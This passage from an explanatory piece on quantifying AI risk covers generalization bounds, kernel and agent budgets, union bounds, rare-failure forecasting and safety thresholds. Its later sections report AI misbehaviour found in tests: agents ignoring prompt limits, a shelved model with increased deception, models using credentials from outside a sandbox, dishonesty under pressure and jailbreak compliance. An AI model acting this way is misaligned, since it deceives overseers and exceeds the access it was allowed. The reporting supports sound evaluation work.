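The tokens in a text aren't independent, so the simple formula has to treat each document as one example. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. According to Finzi and colleagues, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues still obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2024, but they had to compress the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance. Lotfi's team then counted tokens instead of documents and obtained a bound for LLaMA 2. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that this bound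 holds for a version with weights compressed to 2 bits, and not necessarily for the original.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-based bound and studied models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their worked estimate assumes one parameter for every 20 training tokens and 3 bits per parameter, so the model's size is about 0.1 nats per training token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Multiplying this by 11, roughly the loss from guessing uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens, adds about 1.2 to the bound. Smaller terms bring the allowance to 1.8.

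The training loss is about 2, and the proved bound on the loss is about 3.8. A loss of 2 is like guessing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 is like guessing among about 45, which is far better than guessing among 50,000. The analysis predicts that the gap between the training loss and the bound will shrink as models and their training data grow together.

However, the bound covers only new continuations of passages from the training data, not new prompts from users. Like the LLaMA 2 bound, it applies to a compressed version of the model.

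*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the features it uses instead of by its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, it reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for blind guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. The bound is like narrowing the next token down from 50,000 candidates to 29,000, while the measured loss is like narrowing it down to about 165. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing.

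Papers on language models usually call a bound non-vacuous if it guarantees that the model does better than random guessing. This is a weak standard, but a bound that fails to meet it isn't strictly vacuous, because a model that is confidently wrong can do worse than random guessing.

Developers can also apply these bounds to a choice of prompt, which is much shorter than a list of weights. But a prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 still has a log(1/P) of about 541 if all prompts are equally probable, so 200 examples give an allowance of 117%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reduces the allowance by using more informative starting probabilities. If those probabilities favoured plausible prompts enough to reduce log(1/P) to 150, the allowance would be 62%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this work to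 models that learn from automatically checked answers.

All generalization bounds of this kind have a confidence level, because a training set can by chance be easier than the distribution it came from. They also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. A bound on a chatbot's loss on web text therefore doesn't limit how often it will give harmful answers to its users.

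### Proved and measured values

A developer could truthfully say that every model in this table has a mathematical guarantee of its performance, but the table also shows how much weaker those guarantees are than the models' actual performance.

| Model | Proved | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of 4 numbers, cubic proof | accuracy at least 95.3% | 99.92% |
| Largest of 20 numbers, cubic proof | accuracy at least 88.4% | about 99.5% |
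| Rearrangements of 5 objects, average | accuracy at least 50.4% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, randomised network | error at most 16–22% | at most about 3% |
| GPT-2 Small | loss at most 14.84 bits | 7.37 bits |

For a deployment decision, a test on held-out data is usually the better choice. Like a generalization bound, it has a confidence level and assumes an unchanged distribution, but it gives a much tighter upper bound on the error. Generalization bounds are more useful for explaining why large networks work on new data. Proofs from the weights remove the confidence level, and in principle they could cover failures too rare for any test to find. To show that a failure rate is at most one in a million, a proof would have to leave at most one input in a million unsettled, but the cubic proof for four numbers leaves nearly one in twenty.

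## Limiting steps and queries, and adding up the risk

A failure rate per step limits the total risk only if the number of steps is also limited. Suppose the accounts agent makes a serious mistake on at most one step in 10,000. Over 500 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most 5%. Over a million steps, the same rate allows a mistake in almost every run. A claim about total risk therefore needs stated bounds on both the rate and the number of steps, just as concrete security pairs an attacker's chance of success with limits on time and queries.

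### Proved, enforced and observed limits

There are three ways to get a limit on steps, time or money:

- **Proved:** someone shows, before the system runs, that it can't use more than a certain amount.
- **Enforced:** a counter or timer stops the system when it reaches the limit. This kind of limit is a budget.
- **Observed:** someone reports the most that the system used in past runs.

A run can take more steps than any run observed before it. If 1,000 independent runs took at most 312 steps, the chance that the next one will take more is at most 1 in 1,001, but if it does, it could take 313 steps or 300,000.

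An airbag controller has to finish on time always, not just usually. Engineers who build controllers for cars and aircraft therefore need the **worst-case execution time** of a task, which *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) defines as the longest time the task can take under any feasible scenario.

Suppose a loop makes at most 480 passes, and each pass takes at most 200 processor cycles if the data it needs is in the cache, a small, fast memory. If the data is always there, the loop takes at most 96,000 cycles, or 0.96 milliseconds on a processor that runs 100 million cycles a second. But a pass may take 50 cycles longer if its data isn't in the cache. An analysis that can't rule this out has to add 50 cycles to every pass, which raises the bound to 1.2 milliseconds, even if the delay happens only once. In *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues name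 caches among the processor features that make these bounds hard to find. The true worst case lies between the longest observed time and the proved bound.

Some engineers take the longest measured time and add a margin of, say, 20%. The *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* from TUHH, a technical university in Hamburg, calls this "highly unsafe", because nothing guarantees that the measured inputs include the worst one. Proofs don't work well for systems as complex as Linux, which can be in too many different states, according to *From Tracepoints to Timeliness*. In *LLTA*, Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026) complain that existing analysis tools are either closed-source or don't give a bound for any real microcontroller. Their own tool is open-source, runs on ordinary hardware, and reports when a result is unsound because of the program or the device.

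A limit based on measurements can still be useful if it is labeled as one. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a radar system that must process each frame by a deadline. The paper sets the system's time limit at the 99.9th percentile of the measured times plus 5%. It also fits a curve to the slowest frames in a sample of 10,000 and extrapolates to the time that one frame in a million would exceed. That time is 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds above the limit, so by this estimate more than one frame in a million will exceed the limit. The paper therefore presents its record of meeting deadlines as an empirical result "rather than a proof".

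### How Linux limits programs in its kernel

Linux's eBPF system lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A program that never finished could freeze the whole machine, so a **verifier** first examines each program and rejects any it can't show will stay within fixed limits.

eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains how it works. The verifier goes through the program one instruction at a time and tracks the range of values that each variable could have. If a variable is between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is above 20, the verifier follows both branches, one with the range 10 to 20 and the other with 21 to 30. It counts the instructions it inspects on all branches together. These are the main rules:

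- The verifier inspects at most one million instructions per program. Before version 5.2 of Linux, the limit was about 128,000.
- The program itself can contain up to a million instructions, but only 4,096 if the user who loads it lacks special privileges, as *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) explains.
- Since version 5.3, a program can contain loops if the verifier can follow them to the end. Every pass counts towards the million.
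- A program can hand over to another program, which has its own limit of a million.

Suppose a loop examines a network packet byte by byte, and the packet's length is a 16-bit number. The loop could make up to 65,535 passes, so a loop body of only 16 instructions would exceed the million-instruction limit. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* recommends adding a line that caps the loop at 100 passes, since the first part of a packet is usually enough. The proof is then possible because the program itself enforces the cap.

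The BPF verifier may reject a harmless program. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, notes that even modest nested loops can reach the limit, and proposes a way to verify ordinary loops without following each pass. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* says that the only way to know whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it.

The one-million limit is based on how long checking takes. The patch that introduced it, *bpf* (2019), explains that a typical computer could by then inspect a million instructions in a tenth of a second. An accepted program may take longer than that to run. Since version 5.17, programs have been able to call a helper function that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times, and the verifier doesn't check each repetition.

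Raj Sahu used this helper to write a program with a loop of 100,000 passes inside a loop of 1,000. It prints "Hello World" 100 million times and takes about two minutes. At the same speed, two nested loops of the maximum length would take more than two years. The program always terminates, as the verifier guarantees, but that is too long for code to run in a kernel. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) argue that helper functions let accepted programs violate all of the verifier's guarantees, and that checking programs in advance isn't enough.

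Kernel developers have therefore added limits that apply while a program runs. One Linux kernel change limits certain loops to 250 milliseconds. Reading the clock on every pass would be slow, so the loop counts down and the kernel reads the clock only when the count reaches zero. If each pass is slow, the loop can overrun the limit before the next reading. Alden (2025) reports on a proposal to allow any running program to be interrupted. But Linux Plumbers Conference's *When BPF programs need to die* (2023) points out that a feature for ending programs early couldn't automatically release the resources they had taken.

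### Budgets for an AI agent

Developers can limit an AI agent's resources in the same ways. Observed limits come from logs of past runs. The table shows what the other two kinds of limit require.

| Resource | To prove a limit | To enforce a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | a maximum number of steps and of tokens per step | a counter that blocks further calls to the model |
| Tool calls | a maximum number of steps and of calls per step | a counter that blocks further calls to tools |
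| Time | a maximum time for every step, including outside services | a timer that stops the process |
| Spending | fixed prices and limits on everything the agent pays for | a prepaid account that can't go below zero |

As with the step bounds discussed earlier, the proof usually relies on a limit that the program around the model enforces.

The arithmetic has to include everything that uses the resource. An agent that takes at most 500 steps and writes at most 4,000 tokens per step writes at most 2 million tokens. If it also rereads up to 100,000 tokens of earlier work at each step, it reads up to 50 million, so a budget based only on written tokens would miss most of the usage.

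A program that the agent can't change has to count the agent's steps and enforce the limit. An instruction in the prompt to stop after 500 steps isn't enough, because the agent may ignore it. If the agent can start other agents, their steps have to count toward the same limit, or each new agent will get another 500 steps.

A budget can also be overrun, like the 250-millisecond limit. Suppose a program allows a new call whenever recorded spending is below $100, but can record the price of each call only after it finishes. If recorded spending is $99 and the agent starts 20 calls at once, each costing up to $2, the total can reach $139. The program can prevent this by reserving the maximum price of each call before starting it.

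An agent can still do harm while staying within an enforced limit. For example, a $100 budget for model use doesn't stop it from transferring $1 million to the wrong supplier, which may take only one tool call. Limiting that harm requires a separate cap on the size of transfers.

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. If a timer stops an agent after it has taken money out of one account but before it has paid that money into another, the books will be wrong and the ledger may be left locked. Databases avoid this with transactions, which make either all of a group of changes or none of them. But a transaction can't take back an email the agent has sent. A developer can reduce the problem by setting an earlier limit, after which the agent may only finish or undo what it has started.

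### Adding the risk of each step

The simplest way to add up risk is the **union bound**. If A₁ to A_n are the events that step 1 fails, step 2 fails and so on, then

P(at least one step fails) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_n).

If each of n steps fails with probability at most p, the probability that at least one fails is at most n × p. This bound holds even if the failures are not independent. Adding the steps' failure probabilities counts a run once for each step that fails in it, so a run with three failures is counted three times. The probability of at least one failure counts that run only once, so the sum can be higher than the true probability but never lower.

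With a failure rate of 10^-4 per step and 10,000 steps, the union bound is 1, which is vacuous. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10^-4)^10,000, or about 63%. If either all steps of a run fail or none do, it is only 0.01%. It is 100% if the agent makes exactly one mistake in every run, at a random step, since each step still fails with probability 10^-4. Proving a bound below 1 therefore requires an assumption that rules out this last agent.

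| Failure rate per step | Union bound for 10,000 steps | If steps are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 100% | 63% |
| 10^-5 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10^-6 | 1% | 0.995% |

Keeping the total under 1% therefore requires a rate of about 10^-6 per step. At that rate, assuming independence barely changes the total, so there's little reason to assume it.

The per-step failure rate has to hold for every step of a real run. An agent may be more likely to fail at step 9,000 than at step 1, because it has more text to keep track of and may be building on an earlier mistake. If testers measured the rate only on fresh tasks, the total risk they add up could be far too low. It may be better to test whole runs, because the steps within a run then don't have to be independent. Showing at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail takes about 300 runs without a failure. At 10,000 steps each, that is 3 million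 steps, the same number needed to show a rate below 10^-6 per step.

Some agents run indefinitely, so a claim about their total risk has to specify a period. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities. If an agent takes 10,000 steps a day and has a failure rate of 10^-6 per step, the risk is about 1% a day. Over a year, the risk is about 97% if failures are independent, and the union bound is vacuous because it is above 1. Keeping the risk for the whole year under 1% would require a failure rate below about 2.7 × 10^-9 per step.

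### Why copies of one model fail together

The union bound also covers many agents running at once, but it doesn't show whether their failures will be spread out or happen together. Copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the accounts agent, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. On average one copy fails per day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy fails on a given day, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 9 million days. If the only cause of failure is a new date format that a bank introduces for all its customers at once, the chance that at least one copy fails on a given day is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 copies then fail together.

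Shared weaknesses also make it risky to have one copy check another. If each misses a dangerous transfer with probability 10^-4, multiplying gives a 10^-8 chance that both miss it, but only if their misses are independent. Otherwise the chance can be as high as 10^-4, in which case the second copy adds nothing. Even separately written programs have this problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written by different people, on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict.

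### A billion users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user sends one request a week and the failure rate is one in a million, the expected number of failures is 1,200 a week. One request per user is a low estimate of usage, and most people would call one in a million a very low failure rate.

Here n × p is far above 1, so it doesn't usefully bound the probability of at least one failure. It still equals the expected number of failures, even if failures aren't independent. To expect less than one failure a week, the company would need a failure rate below about 8 × 10^-10. To keep the chance of at least one failure in a week under 1% using the union bound, it would need a rate below about 8 × 10^-12. Showing this directly at 95% confidence would take about 360 billion trials without a failure.

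### Forecasting the worst queries

Since nobody can run that many tests, Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) tried to predict large-scale failures from small tests. They measured each query's **elicitation probability**, the probability that the model responds to it with a specified behaviour. A query that seems harmless after one response may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than a small test.

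Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a probability of at least 10^-6 and the top 0.1% have at least 10^-4. Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from -6 to -4. The forecast assumes that each further factor of ten does the same. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^-1.8, or 1.7%.

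Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries with higher scores. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

With only ten points, chance matters a lot. If the top 0.1% in the example had come out at 10^-4.5 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3%, almost six times lower.

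For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They calculated the probability that each of four models would respond with one specific harmful sentence. From 100 to 1,000 of the queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Jones and colleagues report these results:

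- The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000.
- The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.
- The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

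If the 72% figure and the average error come from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average difference between forecast and true probability was below 0.02.

They also forecast the total risk when the model answers each query once. For queries with probabilities p₁ to p_n, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n). The formula assumes that, once the queries are fixed, the model's random choices in one answer don't affect another. The total could be high even when no single query had a high probability. In a smaller test that sampled real answers and searched them for a keyword, the forecasts for the worst query were much better, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

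The method gives a forecast rather than a bound, because it doesn't guarantee how often the result will be right. An upper bound with 95% confidence should be too low in at most 5% of tests, but these forecasts were too low in 34%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they give no uncertainty estimates and that a small test may not reach the extreme part of the distribution. As with RareTrap and the secret password, the ten highest scores may show no sign of a rare phrase that reliably makes the model comply.

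The forecasts also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, but attackers change their queries when they see what works. In the experiments, deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to 1.2 billion requests a week is an increase of six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked the pattern over that range.

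## Setting the threshold that a bound must meet

A test may show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on at most 0.5% of ledgers, but somebody has to decide whether 0.5% is good enough. An **acceptance threshold** is the value, fixed in advance, that a measured or proved bound must meet. Without one, whoever wants to release the system can decide after seeing the result that it is acceptable.

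### What a threshold has to specify

For the agent that reconciles a company's accounts, a complete threshold might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | share of ledgers in which the agent matches at least one entry to the wrong payment |
| Value | at most 0.5% |
| Confidence level | 95%, for the upper bound and not just the observed rate |
| Test | 947 random ledgers from last quarter, with an accountant as judge and at most one failure |
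| Date fixed | 1 March, two weeks before testing starts |
| If the agent misses it | the agent may suggest matches but can't post them |

The threshold should depend on how much harm the organisation can tolerate. If the finance department processes 200 ledgers a year and can tolerate one bad ledger, it needs a failure rate of at most 0.5%. A company with 2 million ledgers would get 10,000 bad ones at that rate, so it needs a much lower threshold.

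The design of the test matters too, because a larger test that allows some failures can reject fewer good systems by chance without making it easier for bad ones to pass. By the zero-failure formula, 59 trials without a failure support "under 1 in 20" at 95% confidence. But a system with a true failure rate of 1%, five times better than required, will fail at least once in 59 trials about 45% of the time. If testers run 181 trials and allow up to four failures, the confidence level is still 95% and the same system passes about 96% of the time.

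### Harm, capability and computing power

Thresholds for advanced AI models come in three kinds:

- A **risk threshold** limits the probability and size of a harm, for example a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people.
- A **capability threshold** names something that a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would call for stronger safeguards.
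- A **compute threshold** is a number of arithmetic operations used in training, above which extra rules apply.

People want to limit harm, but nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Developers can test what a model can do, so they use capability as a stand-in for risk. Before training a model, they can also estimate how many operations the training will take, so legislators use that amount of computation as a stand-in for capability.

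A threshold can mislead when it uses capability as a stand-in for risk, or training compute as a stand-in for capability. A very capable model may pose little risk if few people can use it and its safeguards work. A model trained with little compute may be very capable if its developer has found a more efficient way to train it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability thresholds as capabilities that would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without sufficient safeguards. That definition relies on a risk threshold, because someone has to decide which level of risk is intolerable.

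California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, sets a numeric threshold for the size of a harm but not for its probability. Its definition of a catastrophic risk, quoted in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. For the probability, the law requires only a "foreseeable and material risk". Two developers could agree that a model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of contributing to such an incident and still disagree about whether the risk is material.

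### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

AMC 25.1309, European guidance on aircraft design, allows each catastrophic type of failure an average probability of about 10^-9 per flight hour. It derives this limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures accounted for about a tenth of them, or 10^-7 per hour. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. The guidance says they "arbitrarily" assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure, and they divided the 10^-7 equally among them.

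The most famous number in safety engineering is based on an accident record and a guess chosen for convenience. It still works as a threshold because engineers can design to it and regulators can reject designs that don't meet it.

To show that a design meets the threshold, engineers combine the failure rates of its parts. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each fails with probability 10^-3 in a given hour, all three fail in the same hour with probability 10^-9. Engineers know the rates for individual parts because airlines have used thousands of nearly identical pumps and valves for years and recorded the failures. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently. In 1989 an engine broke apart on United Airlines Flight 232, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems at once.

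Software has no comparable record, and Butler and Finelli showed that testers can't establish a failure rate of 10^-9 by running it. Aviation authorities therefore don't require a failure probability for software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI model. Instead, they require a development process that gets stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse.

Other industries use different units. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 10^-4 per reactor per year for core damage. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), puts the limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and regards 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

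Experience can correct such estimates. By 2011, the world's power stations had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and five reactor cores had melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 3,000 reactor-years, or about three times the American benchmark of 10^-4 per reactor-year. Most of these reactors weren't subject to that benchmark, but the record would have cast doubt on any promise that the whole world would meet it.

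AI developers have much less evidence to work from. xAI argues that, unlike in aerospace engineering, the uses of a model are too many and grow too fast for anyone to anticipate them all. Because most people use AI in private, outsiders also report fewer problems than they would on a public website. Developers replace their models so often that the record for one model may still be short when the next arrives.

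### What developers' frameworks commit them to

Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a document that describes how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the idea to its own 2023 proposal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and finds that the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

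Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

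The graders work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had proposed the approach behind the criteria, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. But readers can check the finding on thresholds by searching the frameworks for a number.

Stelling and colleagues argue that every developer accepts some level of risk, whether or not it states one. If it doesn't, outsiders have to infer the level from the safeguards the developer chooses, and they can't tell when the level has changed. They recommend pairs of measurable conditions. For example, if a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous capability, its safeguards must reach a certain score on a separate test. If they don't, development or deployment should pause. Most frameworks instead use phrases such as "may consider" for a step as serious as a pause.

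"Meaningful uplift" is another common phrase. Uplift is how much a model helps someone do something dangerous, compared with what they could do without it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) acknowledges that advanced models working as agents can already provide "meaningful uplift" in several stages of a cyberattack, but doesn't define how much uplift is meaningful.

An experiment can measure uplift. Frontier Model Forum describes one design, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with or without access to a model. If 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 100 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, an increase of 10 percentage points. The 95% interval for that increase runs from about 0 to 20 points. A developer whose threshold was "at most 5 points, at 95% confidence" would have to conclude that the model hadn't met it,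 while a developer whose threshold was "no meaningful uplift" could argue either way.

Capability thresholds also become harder to use as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that leading developers justify releases partly with upper limits on the risk from their models. A benchmark can supply such a limit only while models do badly on it. If a model can't answer questions about laboratory work with viruses, it probably can't guide a novice through that work. Once it answers them better than experts do, the test no longer provides an upper limit on risk, and the developer has to rely on evidence about safeguards.

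### The numbers that xAI adopted and dropped

xAI, which makes the Grok models, was an exception for a while. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) contained a placeholder for one capability threshold, "X% (e.g. 15%)", on a test of practical virology where expert virologists averaged 22.1%. By December 2025, the company had instead adopted two criteria for releasing a model:

- The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, on an internal set of questions about biology and chemistry.
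- The model is dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

Neither criterion still applies. The version of the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without giving values for them. xAI says the final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

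Even while they applied, the criteria gave a quantity and a value but no confidence level or number of trials, which a usable threshold also needs. If a model answers 4 of 100 restricted questions, the observed rate is 4%, which is under 1 in 20, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is 8.9%. Meeting the MASK criterion at 95% confidence would take at least five honest answers in a row, because a model that lied half the time would produce them only about 3% of the time.

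The criteria also had no stated consequence for missing them. xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, even though it had missed the MASK threshold. The company said the results raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. An update to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the criterion made no exception for coding models. It added that xAI hadn't reported whether it had met the threshold on restricted questions.

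Meeting a bound on how often a model answers restricted questions does not show how much harm those answers could cause. Suppose a model answers each restricted question with a probability of 5%. A user who tries 20 rewordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent. A thousand users with one question each would get about 50 answers. Whether any of those answers helps someone build a weapon depends on what it contains and what else the person needs, which the answer rate doesn't measure.

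The MASK threshold is even less closely related to harm. A model that lies under pressure 49% of the time would pass, and AI Lab Watch argues that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing its own goals. A model could be honest throughout the test and still do serious damage by mistake or behave differently elsewhere.

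Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with at most 2% of harmful requests in chat, even when users tried jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, the rate was 30%. The chat result meets a bound of "under 1 in 20", but the AgentHarm rate is six times that limit. A developer who can choose the test after seeing both results can therefore meet the bound without changing the threshold.

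### A shelved model and a "low" risk

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The decision suggests that OpenAI has a standard strict enough to stop a release. But unless OpenAI publishes both the threshold and the model's score, outsiders can't tell whether the model missed by a little or a lot, or whether a later model passed because it improved or because the standard changed.

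In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

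The drop from 39% is large enough to be good evidence of an improvement on this test. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% may be due to chance. If each model faced 1,000 scenarios, 3.1% would be 31 failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 4.2% at 95% confidence.

Getting from 3.1% to "low" takes more information. The scenarios came from a test designed to make misbehaviour possible, so 3.1% isn't the rate in normal use, where it may be much lower. Nor do all of these failures have high stakes, since the model may simply have wanted a file to finish its task. The figure is checkable and useful for comparing models, but the "low" rating concerns the chance of serious harm in real use, which the test doesn't measure. (Models that notice they are in a test make this step harder still.)

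### Ten to the twenty-sixth

The clearest numbers in AI law concern computing power. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that total. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

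New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required a training cost of more than $100 million, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

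A compute threshold has most of the features of a good threshold, including a unit, an exact value, a date and legal consequences. A developer can also tell in advance whether a planned model will cross it. Its weakness is the assumption that dangerous models need that much computing power.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), some of these models set performance records, and Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in training methods. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a social media clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, so the models don't fall below the legal threshold merely because Anthropic left out part of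 their training.

This doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53, which applies to any developer that has trained even one model above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more compute than that. But the law requires a developer to publish a transparency report at release only for a frontier model, so a model just below the threshold doesn't need one, however capable it is.

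Nesov also gives an example of how more efficient training weakens the threshold. Suppose a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If better methods then make training three times as efficient, the next developer can build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, which the unchanged threshold no longer covers. backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres. The law partly allows for this problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

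### A cap on training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss as a different stand-in for capability. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Unlike a count of operations, the loss reflects better training methods as well as more computing power.

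Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so models with the same loss can differ a lot in capability. The table shows the article's figures on Anthropic's internal capability index, as reported by Radar Digital.

| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
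|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | better for GPT-4.5 | 137 for GPT-4.5, 149 for o3 |

The comparisons are rough because the index results come from different test settings, but a cap on loss would have treated the three Sonnet models as equally advanced and GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3. Kaplan also warns that a cap could push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has alignment risks of its own.

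Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a developer could cheat under a proposal that forbids perplexity that is too low. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, its loss and perplexity are infinite on any text with a Z in it. This model would comply, although it could be extremely capable at writing without the letter Z.

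An auditor would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They also expect cases where it is unclear whether a developer has cheated, such as when it changes how it splits text into tokens. They still support a cap, preferably applied by an independent party and combined with limits on other kinds of progress. They think a cap is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because a cap is a concrete number.

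Anthropic's alternative tests what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal work. These tests measure the risk more directly, but they leave more room for disagreement about whether a developer has exceeded the threshold.

### Should the threshold be a number?

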